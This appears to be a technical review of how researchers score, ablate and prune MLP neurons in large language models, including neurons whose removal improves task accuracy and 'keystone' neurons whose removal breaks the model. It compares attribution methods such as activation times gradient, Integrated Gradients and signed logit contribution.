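# Neurons that are highly active yet harm model performance: how they are found, pruned and tested in large language models

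## What it means for a neuron to be active and harmful

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, each of which outputs one number for every token the network processes. Pruning means deleting neurons or other parts of the network after training. Engineers usually prune to save memory and computing time, so they try to remove the parts that matter least to accuracy.

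Experiments mostly support the assumption that more active neurons matter more to performance. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) scored neurons in task-specific models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters by how selectively they fired on the model's task. Pruning about 30 to 35% of the neurons, chosen from the less critical ones, reduced accuracy but preserved much of it. Pruning about 10%, chosen from the most critical ones, completely destroyed performance.

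In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons by how much each seemed to contribute to the model's answer. They then deleted some of the highest-ranked ones in a single layer, whereas pruning ordinarily removes the lowest-ranked. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, rose from 75.19% to 82.35%. Deleting neurons at random left it at 75.19%, so the gain depended on which neurons were deleted.

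The ranking measures how strongly a neuron pushes the model toward the answer it gives, and that answer is sometimes wrong. This only partly explains how a highly ranked neuron can be harmful, because highly ranked neurons also push strongly toward right answers, and in other cases deleting top-ranked neurons ruins the model. To see how both results are possible, we have to look at what a neuron does.

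### Inside the MLP block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and updates it at each layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and in Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks compute something from the stream and add the result back to it, which researchers call reading from the stream and writing to it.

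After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. On a yes/no question, the answer depends on whether "yes" or "no" has the larger logit.

Older transformers used a simple two-matrix MLP. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models use a gated one with three:

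MLP(x) = down(act(gate(x)) × up(x))

Here x is the residual stream after a normalization step. The gate and up matrices each turn its 4,096 numbers into 14,336 (the sizes are again those of Llama-3.1-8B). The function act takes each number in the gate's output and returns a value close to zero if the number is strongly negative, and close to the number itself if it is large and positive. The × multiplies the results by the up matrix's output, entry by entry, and the down matrix turns the 14,336 products back into 4,096 numbers for the stream.

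Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, take this formula apart one neuron at a time. Neuron j owns one row of the gate matrix, g, one row of the up matrix, u, and one column of the down matrix, d. Its activation is the number

a = act(g · x) × (u · x)

and what it adds to the stream is a × d. The block's output is the sum of 14,336 such terms, apart from bias terms in models that have them. Training fixes d, the neuron's write vector, and from token to token only the multiplier a changes. So a neuron always adds the same vector, in varying amounts.

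A neuron's activation can be negative. Suppose g · x is 3 and u · x is −2. Swish, which Llama models use for act, turns 3 into about 2.86. Multiplying by −2 gives an activation of about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts about 5.7 times its write vector. If u · x were 2, the neuron would add that amount instead. A "highly active" neuron is therefore one whose activation is far from zero in either direction, and we need to know the activation's sign to tell whether the neuron raised or lowered the scores of the tokens its write vector favors. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that in gated models nearly half the components behind a prediction have negative activations.

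### Taking a neuron out

The simplest way to remove a neuron is zero ablation, which sets its activation to zero during a run so that its term drops out of the sum. Pruning makes the removal permanent by setting weights to zero. In a gated block without bias terms, zeroing the neuron's gate row is enough, because act(0) is 0 and this makes the whole product zero.

The two operations give the same result at a single token, but they often differ in how many tokens they affect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, intervened only at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model produces its answer. Pruning removes a neuron at every position of every text the model processes, so it can cause damage that a last-token experiment would not detect.

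Setting a neuron to zero can also hurt a model by removing a nearly constant contribution that it relies on. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong options. Zeroing twelve selected neurons shrank the gap by 27%, while zeroing twelve random ones barely changed it. By the usual standard, this means the selected neurons matter for capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with the values the same neurons had on other capital questions, the gap barely changed. The activations were similar across questions, typically varying by 0.12 against an average size of about 2.5. Zeroing had removed a steady contribution to the answer, and there was no sign that the neurons held information specific to any one capital, such as Paris.

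If accuracy rises when somebody zeroes a group of neurons, the group may have been carrying out faulty reasoning, or it may only have been adding a constant bias toward one answer. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average, or with its activation on a different prompt, can help to tell these apart. The choice of replacement doesn't always matter. When Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a prediction, the share of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points across the three methods.

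### Firing, credit and removal

People may call a neuron "important" because it fires strongly, because an attribution method estimates that it contributes a lot to an output, or because removing it in an experiment changes the output. Much of the confusion about harmful neurons comes from treating evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another.

High activation is the weakest of these guides to a neuron's effect. A neuron may be highly active but have a short write vector, or one that points in a direction irrelevant to the answer, or other neurons may cancel its contribution. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) picked 100 neurons in LLaMA 2-7B for high activation alone and intervened on them to try to lower the model's scores on four language tasks. Accuracy changed by 1% or less of its starting value on three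 tasks and rose on the fourth. Intervening on the same number of neurons chosen by their own attribution method cut accuracy by 51% on average. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, conclude that activation size reflects "computational load rather than functional criticality".

A neuron's high activation doesn't by itself show whether the model needs it. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for units that stay highly active across very different prompts. Switching off a few dozen of them reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores to zero on every benchmark tested. Removing other highly active units may have no noticeable effect.

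Attribution scores do better because they partly account for the direction in which a neuron pushes the model's output, but they are still estimates. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that attribution patching, a common gradient-based method, gives a linear approximation of a neuron's causal role and does not test that role directly.

Oskin measured the gap between components' contributions to a logit and the effect of removing them in a 12-layer model built on the GPT-2 small design. Each logit in this model is exactly the sum of a signed contribution from each component and a share from the input embeddings. Removing a set of components lowered the logit by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions. The remaining components received different inputs, and their changed outputs offset about half of the expected drop. The effect of removing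 components therefore has to be measured by ablation and can't be calculated from their contributions alone.

The choice of score affects how precisely removing components targets a chosen token. Oskin measured this precision by dividing the drop in the token's logit by the average disturbance to all other tokens. With 64 components removed, the ratio was 5.5 for a ranking by signed contribution, 3.2 when the ranking ignored the sign, and 2.7 for a ranking by activation. Ignoring the sign mixes components that push toward the token with others that push against it, and removing the latter can raise the logit. The sign is especially important when looking for harmful neurons, since they are likely to push against the right answer.

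### When a neuron counts as harmful

A neuron is harmful if removing it, alone or in a group, improves a stated measure of performance on data not used to choose it. Harm is specific to a task, a measure and a data set, so a harmful neuron may no longer be harmful when any of these changes.

The task is the most obvious of these. A neuron that adds a little to the logit of "yes" on every question will help where most answers are yes and hurt where most are no. Li and colleagues found something similar in a real model, though with groups of neurons. They looked in LLaMA 2-7B for neurons that helped or hindered sentiment classification, and separately for neurons that helped or hindered commonsense questions. Then they doubled the activations of the helpful ones and zeroed the others:

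| Neurons adjusted for | Accuracy on sentiment | Accuracy on commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +10.7% | −11.8% |
| Commonsense | −18.3% | +10.7% |

These changes are relative to a starting accuracy of 56% on both tasks, so the gains are about 6 percentage points and the losses about 7 and 10. The test used 100 questions per task, each in three versions with the options reshuffled. Because the intervention combines doubling with zeroing, the losses can't be attributed to the removed neurons alone. Still, a change that improves one task can damage another, so describing neurons as "bad" is incomplete without specifying the task.

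Whether a neuron counts as harmful can also depend on the measure. Li and colleagues raised LLaMA 2-13B's sentiment accuracy by 2.9% relative to its starting value, but the number of questions the model got right in at least two of the three reshuffled versions did not improve. Oskin explains that removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization step divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow together. The right answer's logit may therefore rise while its lead over the runner-up shrinks. In some of the models Oskin tested, the raw logit and the lead indicated opposite effects up to 45% of the time.

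These methods use a set of examples, called the adaptation set, to score neurons and decide how many to prune. The test set contains examples that were used for neither purpose. Ali and colleagues report error rates on both sets for LLaMA 2-7B-Chat on SST2, a collection of film-review sentences that the model must label positive or negative. Pruning neurons in layer 10 lowered the error rate from 20.0% to 0.0% on the adaptation set and from 11.13% to 6.46% on the test set.

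The first result sounds better than the test result but is much weaker evidence of harm. The standard adaptation set has ten examples, so a 20% error rate is two mistakes. The search tries at least eight pruning levels in each of 32 layers, or at least 256 candidates, and some of them could fix two mistakes by luck. The test result amounts to about 40 fewer mistakes on 872 sentences, which does support a claim of harm.

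The smallest group pruned in that search is 5% of a layer, or about 550 neurons in this model. If pruning a group raises accuracy on a task, the group as a whole did more harm than good on that task, but some of its neurons may still have been useful.

### What different papers count

Papers define "neuron" differently. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can refer to a single dimension of any activation in the network, but uses it for the hidden units of the MLP block, measured just before the down matrix. Yavuz does the same. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) uses it for any single row or column of the model's parameter matrices. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts attention channels, listing 737,280 neurons in the MLP gates of Gemma-3-12b-it and 393,216 in its attention blocks.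 Oskin calls the combined set "components" rather than neurons.

The number of neurons in a model therefore depends on the definition used. For Llama-3.1-8B, Ali and colleagues score 458,752 neurons (32 layers × 14,336 MLP hidden units). Ji and colleagues count 1,245,184 for the same architecture because they treat the rows or columns of every linear projection, including those in attention, as neurons. Qin and colleagues report that five neurons make up 2.21 in every hundred million in Llama-3-8B, which has the same MLP dimensions. That implies a total of roughly 226 million, almost 500 times the number of MLP hidden units.

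Percentages also depend on what a paper counts as a neuron. Ji and colleagues switched off 90 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.0072% of the model's neurons by their count. Dividing 90 by the number of MLP hidden units would nearly triple that share, but the result would be wrong because their search also covers attention channels. Counts based on different definitions of a neuron can't be converted into one another.

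## Ranking neurons by activation, gradients and signed contribution

The most direct way to learn how a neuron affects an answer is to remove it (ablation) and run the model again. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so testing each one would take 458,752 runs for every prompt. Researchers therefore compute a quick score for every neuron and ablate only the few that stand out. The score they choose determines which neurons they test, and common scores can give the same neuron opposite rankings.

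### Three neurons, three rankings

When a neuron is active at the position where a model predicts its next token, its write vector raises or lowers that token's logit by a certain amount per unit of activation. Multiplying this amount by the activation gives the neuron's signed contribution.

| Neuron | Activation | Change in logit per unit | Signed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
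| B | 1.5 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| C | 6 | −0.3 | −1.8 |

From highest to lowest, the order is A, C, B by activation; C, B, A by size of contribution, ignoring sign; and B, A, C by signed contribution. Neuron A is the most active but hardly affects this token. Neuron C has the largest contribution, but it is negative, so C ranks last when we keep the sign.

All the rankings in this example describe effects on the token the model predicted, so none of them identifies a harmful neuron. If that token is correct, C lowers the correct answer's logit, and removing C would raise it by about 1.8. If the token is wrong, C lowers the logit of a mistake, and B is the neuron to suspect. A researcher can compute the scores without knowing the correct answers, but needs those answers to judge whether a neuron is harmful.

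C may be harmless even when the predicted token is right. If C lowers the logits of all possible answers by 1.8, removing it leaves their order unchanged. C does harm only if it lowers the right answer's logit relative to another answer's.

### Mean absolute activation

The simplest score is the average size of a neuron's activation over the N examples in the adaptation set:

score(j) = (1/N) × Σ |aⱼ(xᵢ)|

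Here aⱼ(xᵢ) is neuron j's activation on example i. Computing the score takes one forward pass, an ordinary run of the model, per example. Without the absolute value, the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron would partly cancel. The average doesn't distinguish steady firing from occasional strong firing, so a neuron that outputs 2 on every example gets the same score as one that outputs 20 on every tenth example and zero on the rest.

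The larger problem is that this score leaves out the write vector. One of the baselines in *NEAT* (2025), which looks for neurons tied to particular concepts, partly fixes this by multiplying the size of the activation by the length of the write vector. This product measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, but not in which direction.

Researchers had met a similar problem when comparing the vectors that transformers assign to tokens. They often used cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split this measure into one term per dimension and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated it. A single large entry can have this effect. If two vectors with 768 entries both have 50 in the same position, and every other entry is independently +1 or −1 at random, their cosine similarity is about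 0.77 even though the other 767 entries are unrelated.

Those dimensions belong to token vectors and are not MLP neurons, but they showed that a large value inside a model can dominate a measurement without carrying much information about the token. Sun and colleagues, whose results Oskin discusses, later found that a few very large and nearly constant activations act as bias terms in the residual stream. The model may therefore still rely on a large value that distorts a similarity measure.

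### Activation times gradient

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an activation changes slightly. It includes the neuron's direct effect on the logits and its effects through later layers. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives the score

score(j) = aⱼ × ∂F/∂aⱼ

where F is whichever output the researcher wants to explain, such as the logit or the log probability of the predicted token.

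*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* derives this score as an estimate of the effect of zero ablation. This effect is F(a) − F(0), where F(a) is the output when the neuron's activation is a. If F were a straight line with slope F′(a), the effect would be exactly a × F′(a). The estimate is more accurate the closer F is to a straight line between zero and the actual activation.

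Computing this score for every neuron in the model on one example takes only one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared it with simpler scores on Llama-3.1-8B. To find small groups of neurons that the model reuses across prompts, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt, then grouped those that often appeared together. They counted a prompt as explained if some group passed two ablation tests on it. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction mostly intact.

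| Score used to pick neurons (sign ignored) | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of write vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Groups with their neurons shuffled | 2.91% |

The researchers made the shuffled groups by swapping neurons within each layer between groups that activation × gradient had found. This baseline is demanding because it keeps the neurons that the best score selected and destroys only the groupings. Picking neurons by activation did no better than this baseline, and accounting for the length of the write vector barely helped. The experiment tested how well each score finds neurons that the model uses together, not neurons that harm its performance. It also ignored the sign of every score, so it could not separate neurons that support a prediction from those that oppose it.

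The choice of F had a smaller effect. The 9.94% figure used the log probability of the model's own top prediction. It fell to 8.88% when Shilov and colleagues used the token that came next in the text, and to 8.74% when they used the top prediction's lead over the runner-up. The choice matters more for finding harmful neurons, because the model's top prediction differs from the correct token exactly when the model makes a mistake.

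Researchers also have to choose which paths through the network the gradient should cover. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scored neurons in Pythia-1B both with the gradient flowing through later MLP blocks and with it blocked there. Blocking it underweights neurons that act through later MLPs, while letting it flow can credit several neurons along a path for the same effect. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024. The top of such a ranking may therefore be fairly stable while the rest depends heavily on technical choices. This is a concern for methods that prune a percentage of a layer, since even 5% of a layer in Llama-3.1-8B is about 700 neurons.

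### Saturation

Activation × gradient fails when an effect levels off. Let α be the fraction of a neuron's actual activation that we keep, so that α = 0 removes the neuron and α = 1 leaves it alone. Suppose the output depends on α like this:

f(α) = 1 − exp(−4α)

The output rises quickly at first and is nearly flat by α = 1, where the gradient is 4 × exp(−4), or about 0.07. Multiplying the gradient by α gives a score of about 0.07. But removing the neuron would lower the output from f(1) to f(0), a drop of 0.98, so the score is about one-thirteenth of the true effect.

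In an extreme case, a gradient-based score is zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a standard example with the function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though setting x to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Input × gradient can also give too much credit. A gated MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input. If we treat the nonlinearity in its activation function as fixed, scaling the input by α multiplies the output by α². The derivative of α² at α = 1 is 2, so input × gradient would credit the input with twice the block's actual output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that credit doubles each time a path passes through such a block, which can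 inflate the scores of early neurons that act through several later MLPs.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient all along the way from a baseline to the actual value, instead of only at the end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The baseline there might be a black image. Applied to one neuron with a baseline of zero, the formula is

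IG(j) = aⱼ × ∫₀¹ F′(α × aⱼ) dα

In the saturation example, the integral of 4 × exp(−4α) from 0 to 1 is 1 − exp(−4), or about 0.98. Removing the neuron would cause exactly this drop.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at n points along the path, usually placed at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. With n = 1, it uses only the endpoint, which is the same as activation × gradient and gives 0.07 in the example. Ten points give 0.80 and fifty give 0.94. Ten points placed in the middle of their intervals would give about 0.98, so a poor result can come from the placement of the points as well as from their number. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, repeat the advice to use more than 50 points. Each point requires its own forward and backward pass, so using 50 points takes about 50 times as much computation as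 activation × gradient.

The match with ablation in the example is no coincidence. Fix everything that happens before neuron j, along with the other neurons in its layer, and let the later layers respond normally. Define G(α) = F(α × aⱼ), the output when we scale this one activation by α. By the chain rule, G′(α) = aⱼ × F′(α × aⱼ), which is what the formula integrates. The integral of a function's slope is its total change, so

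IG(j) = G(1) − G(0) = F(aⱼ) − F(0)

and the right-hand side is the effect of zero ablation. The baseline need not be zero. If it is the neuron's average activation, the integral equals the effect of replacing the activation with that average. If it is the activation from another run, the integral equals the effect of swapping that activation in, which researchers call activation patching.

Ali and colleagues score neurons by their effect on the model's top logit. They scale a neuron's gate weights up from zero, rather than its activation. Gate weights act at every position in the text, so the integral for one neuron equals the effect of pruning it, not just of switching it off at the last token. The paper also mentions an earlier variant of Integrated Gradients that finds neurons that copy answers from the prompt.

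If Integrated Gradients for a single neuron equals the effect of ablating it, there is little reason to compute it, since ablation takes one extra forward pass and the integral takes about fifty forward and backward passes. For all the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the integral would take about 23 million pairs of passes per example. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together reduces this to 1,600 pairs, because one 50-point path scores all 14,336 neurons in a layer and the model has 32 layers. However, the resulting scores no longer equal the effects of ablating individual neurons.

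### Scaling a whole layer together

When we scale every neuron in a layer from zero at the same time, the scores still sum exactly to F with the layer intact minus F with the whole layer at zero. This property is called completeness, and *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) traces it to the fundamental theorem of calculus. Completeness fixes the total, but each neuron's share depends on the path.

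Two small examples show how wrong a ranking can be. In both, a layer has two neurons with activations a₁ = a₂ = 1, and the output is 1 when both are on.

Integrated gradients can give a neuron a score smaller than the effect of removing it. In a layer where two neurons work only as a pair, the output is F = a₁ × a₂. If both activations are 1, the method scores each neuron by integrating its gradient along a path that raises both activations from 0 to 1. At a fraction α along the path, each neuron's gradient is α, so each neuron scores ½. Removing either one, however, reduces the output from 1 to 0.

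In the other layer, the neurons are backups for each other, and F equals a₁ + a₂, capped at 1. The gradient for each neuron is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 after the sum reaches the cap. Each neuron again scores ½, but removing either one does not change F.

| Layer | Score of each neuron | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons work as a pair | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
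| Neurons are backups | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating neurons with identical scores can therefore have opposite results. Taking more points along the path doesn't help, because both scores of ½ are already exact.

Neurons in real models can back each other up. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six changed most predictions sharply, while removing six random neurons left most of them nearly unchanged. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a test that removes neurons one at a time would have wrongly dismissed them all.

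Papers also use the name Integrated Gradients for several different calculations inside a network. Arora and colleagues describe three:

- Conductance scales the model's input from a baseline to its actual value and lets the neurons change as they normally would. At each step it multiplies the gradient for a neuron by the amount that neuron has just changed, and then it adds up the results.
- IG-inputs follows the same path, but it combines the gradients first and multiplies them by the neuron's total change. This is a reasonable approximation if the neuron changes at a steady rate.
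- IG-activations treats the neuron's activation as if it were an input and scales it directly.

Only IG-activations can match an ablation in the way derived above, and only if it changes one neuron's activation at a time. Conductance instead measures how much of the change in output between two inputs passes through a neuron.

Arora and colleagues also found that a method called RelP can outperform Integrated Gradients with less compute. RelP multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient computed in a simplified version of the model. For each input, it holds constant the attention weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function. It also halves the gradient wherever a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, so that both numbers don't get full credit for the same product. The researchers used IG-activations and RelP to pick neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make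 verbs agree with their subjects. With about 200 neurons chosen by RelP, they could almost fully reproduce the model's preference for the right verb form while holding all other MLP neurons at their average activations. RelP did better than Integrated Gradients in almost every comparison, using one backward pass instead of ten.

On a benchmark that scores connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a single-gradient method had an average error of 0.08 on Llama 3.1, while two versions with integration had errors of 0.10 and 0.16. These components are much larger than neurons, so the result may not hold for neurons. Still, Integrated Gradients is exact only for the path it follows, and greater accuracy along that path doesn't always identify the important components better.

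### Signed contribution to a logit

The score from the three-neuron example needs no gradients at all. In a model, the formula is

κⱼ = aⱼ × (dⱼ · wₜ)

where dⱼ is the neuron's write vector and wₜ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of token t. To get wₜ, Oskin takes the token's entry in the unembedding matrix, centers it, multiplies it by the gains of the final normalization step, and divides by the size of the final residual stream. The score costs one forward pass and one dot product per neuron.

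Oskin applied this accounting to 18 models in September 2026, counting both MLP neurons and attention channels as components. Six were 12-layer models trained for the study. The baseline followed the GPT-2 small design, and the other five changed only how the MLP neurons work. The remaining twelve were public models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

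Most of what the components in these models contribute to a prediction cancels out. Across the 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution, and in the baseline they added up to 20 times. At a ratio of seven, a net contribution of +10 logits means that the components together raise the token's logit by 80 and lower it by 70.

This makes it hard to say how many components produce an answer. Oskin counted how many it takes to reach 90% of the total contribution, using three definitions of the total. In the baseline, which has 46,080 components, the median count per prediction was 53 for the net contribution, 11,974 for positive contributions only, and 23,971 for the sum of absolute contributions. For Llama-3.2 1B, the net count was 101 and the absolute count was 63,285.

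Opposing contributions do not necessarily mean that a model is full of harmful neurons. Oskin looked for components that specifically suppress a competing answer, using 100 pairs of text positions in each of six models. The positions in each pair shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. Where one token won, the losing token still had a positive net contribution in at least 95% of pairs, and it lost because the components supporting the winner contributed more. The contributions against the loser were no larger than those against any other token. Removing eight of the components that contributed most strongly against the loser made it win in 8 to 26% of pairs, but Oskin reports that the same would happen with any token.

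A negative contribution to the right answer is weak evidence on its own that a neuron is harmful. Oskin attributes most of these negative contributions to general upkeep of the residual stream, which the model performs regardless of what it is about to predict. A more useful score subtracts a neuron's contribution to the highest-scoring wrong answer from its contribution to the right one, which cancels any effect that is equal on both.

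Oskin tested how precisely each ranking targets the predicted token on the baseline, and also included groups of fewer than 64 components. A higher number means that removing a group lowered that token's logit more, relative to the disturbance elsewhere.

| Ranking | 4 removed | 16 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Contribution, sign ignored | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
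| Activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

In Oskin's comparison, ranking components by signed contribution was the most precise method at every group size. Its precision rose as Oskin removed more components, while the precision of ranking by activation stayed about the same. Ranking by activation selects components whose removal disturbs the entire vocabulary. The comparison covers only one small model, and Oskin removed components that raise the predicted token's score, whereas a search for harmful neurons would usually target components that lower the right answer's score.

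The size of a component's contribution to a token also loosely predicted how much removing the component lowered the token's score, with a correlation of 0.60. When Oskin removed components that supplied less than 5% of the push toward a token, its score fell by about a third of a logit. The drop was about four-fifths of a logit for components that supplied 5 to 15%, and more than two logits for those above 15%.

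Activations in gated models are often negative, and an analysis can easily omit their sign by accident. Oskin used write vectors alone to predict which tokens would gain from amplifying a component. In Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, these predictions were right only 4 to 11% of the time for components with negative activations. Including the activation's sign raised accuracy across all components to 96 and 97%.

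The main weakness of signed contribution is that it counts only direct effects. An early-layer neuron may be essential because a later neuron depends on it, yet score close to zero because it writes almost nothing directly toward the answer. Activation × gradient does count this indirect effect. Signed contribution also tends to favor late layers, whose write vectors line up more closely with the logits. In Oskin's baseline, the later half of the layers received about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from each half had similar effects, changing 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half.

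### Neurons with small activations

A small activation might show that a neuron is unimportant, even though a large one doesn't prove that it matters. Engineers have relied on this to make models faster through sparse activation, which skips neurons that seem unimportant for the current token but may use them again for the next one. Older models such as OPT use the ReLU activation function, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so skipping the neurons that output zero doesn't change the result.

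Newer models use smooth functions such as Swish (also called SiLU) and GELU, which rarely output exactly zero, so skipping neurons in these models means skipping some with small but nonzero outputs. Song and colleagues tested this on PIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. OPT-6.7B lost less than 5% of its accuracy with over 60% of its neurons turned off, but Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost a lot of accuracy with fewer than 20% turned off, even though those were the neurons with the smallest outputs.

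So small activations don't prove that neurons are unimportant, at least as a group. In Llama-3-8B, 20% of a layer is almost 2,900 neurons, and their small contributions can add up, so the experiment doesn't show that any one of them matters much. The researchers also describe recording the output of the activation function, but in a gated model such as Llama, a neuron's activation is that output multiplied by a second number. If they recorded only the first number in Llama, some neurons with a small recorded output could have had a large activation.

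Song and colleagues then compared scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They graded Llama-3-8B's written answers by BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference answers, and switched off attention heads as well as MLP neurons. The model scored 26.52 with nothing switched off.

| Score used to choose what stays on | 90% active | 50% active |
|---|---|---|
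| Size of output | 14.95 | 13.58 |
| Gradient alone | 10.75 | 1.39 |
| Output × gradient, sign ignored | 18.35 | 10.08 |
| Output × gradient | 20.73 | 4.20 |
| Corrected output × gradient | 29.30 | 24.48 |

Output × gradient (another name for activation × gradient) beat output size when a tenth of the components were switched off, but did much worse when half were off. Song and colleagues explain that switching off some neurons changes the gradients and outputs of others, so scores computed in the intact model become inaccurate. Oskin's results suggest another possible reason. Keeping the neurons with the highest signed scores means first removing those that most strongly oppose the predicted token, and much of that opposition seems to serve a general function that the model needs.

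To correct for the dependence between layers, Song and colleagues add a term to each score:

corrected score(j) = aⱼ × gⱼ + ½ × |aⱼ| × √(Σ gₖ²)

Here gⱼ is the gradient for neuron j, and the sum runs over all the neurons in its layer. Switching off a tenth of the components, chosen by this score, improved Llama-3-8B's result from 26.52 to 29.30, Phi-2's from 33.9 to 36.7, and Gemma-2B's from 10.72 to 13.83. The researchers attribute the gains to the removal of redundant neurons with negative scores. If that were right, the score could be used to identify hundreds of harmful neurons with little computation.

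The formula makes this explanation doubtful. A corrected score can be negative only if the neuron's gradient is larger than half the square root of the layer's summed squared gradients, so that neuron alone must supply more than a quarter of the sum. At most three neurons in a layer can meet that condition, and a tenth of an MLP layer in Llama-3-8B is over 1,400 neurons. Almost all the neurons that were off must therefore have had positive corrected scores. If the gradients in a layer are of similar size, the added term is also far larger than the original score, and the ranking becomes nearly the same as a ranking by size of output, which lowered Llama's result to 14.95. If the gains are real, something other than negative corrected scores must account for them.

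## Highly active neurons that the model cannot do without

The most active neurons in a model can include both harmful neurons and neurons the model needs to produce readable text. Deleting the wrong few dozen can make a capable model print the same character over and over, so anyone pruning highly active neurons needs to identify which ones to keep before removing any.

### Massive activations and super weights

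As Qin and colleagues recount, researchers knew that transformers depend on a few extreme values before they looked for essential neurons. Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) showed that disabling certain abnormal weights could significantly damage a model. Sun and colleagues (2024) used the term massive activations for the very large, nearly constant values mentioned earlier, which persist at fixed positions from layer to layer. Yu and colleagues (2025) identified super weights, which are single entries of an MLP down matrix. The whole model's performance can depend on one such entry, although each down matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has about 59 million.

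Massive activations and super weights involve neurons but are not neurons themselves. A super weight is a single entry of one neuron's write vector, so pruning that neuron removes the super weight. A strong activation multiplied by a large entry adds a very large number to one coordinate of the residual stream, which is one way a massive activation could arise. In follow-up work published in 2026, researchers looked for whole neurons, or small groups of them, that a model cannot do without.

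### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues call the persistently active neurons in their study "keystone neurons". To find them, they had each model respond in full to four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a request for a short Python function, and a word problem in Chinese. They averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the generated tokens. For each prompt, they listed the most active neurons in each projection matrix of each layer, then kept only the neurons that appeared on all four lists.

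Taking the intersection removes neurons that are active on only some tasks, such as a neuron that fires strongly on Python but weakly on Chinese. The researchers ranked the remaining neurons and switched off a growing share of them, testing the model each time on general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (Math500), multilingual arithmetic (MGSM) and programming (EvalPlus).

In all 19 models, switching off a small set of neurons reduced all four scores to zero. The table gives the size of the set for five of the models. To measure how much the sets found with different prompts overlap, Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five groups of prompts that shared no questions. For each pair of sets, they divided the number of neurons in both by the number in at least one.

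| Model | Keystone neurons | Share of all neurons | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 0.0024% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 0.0072% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 0.0101% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 0.0835% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 11,483 | 0.1189% | 78.7% |

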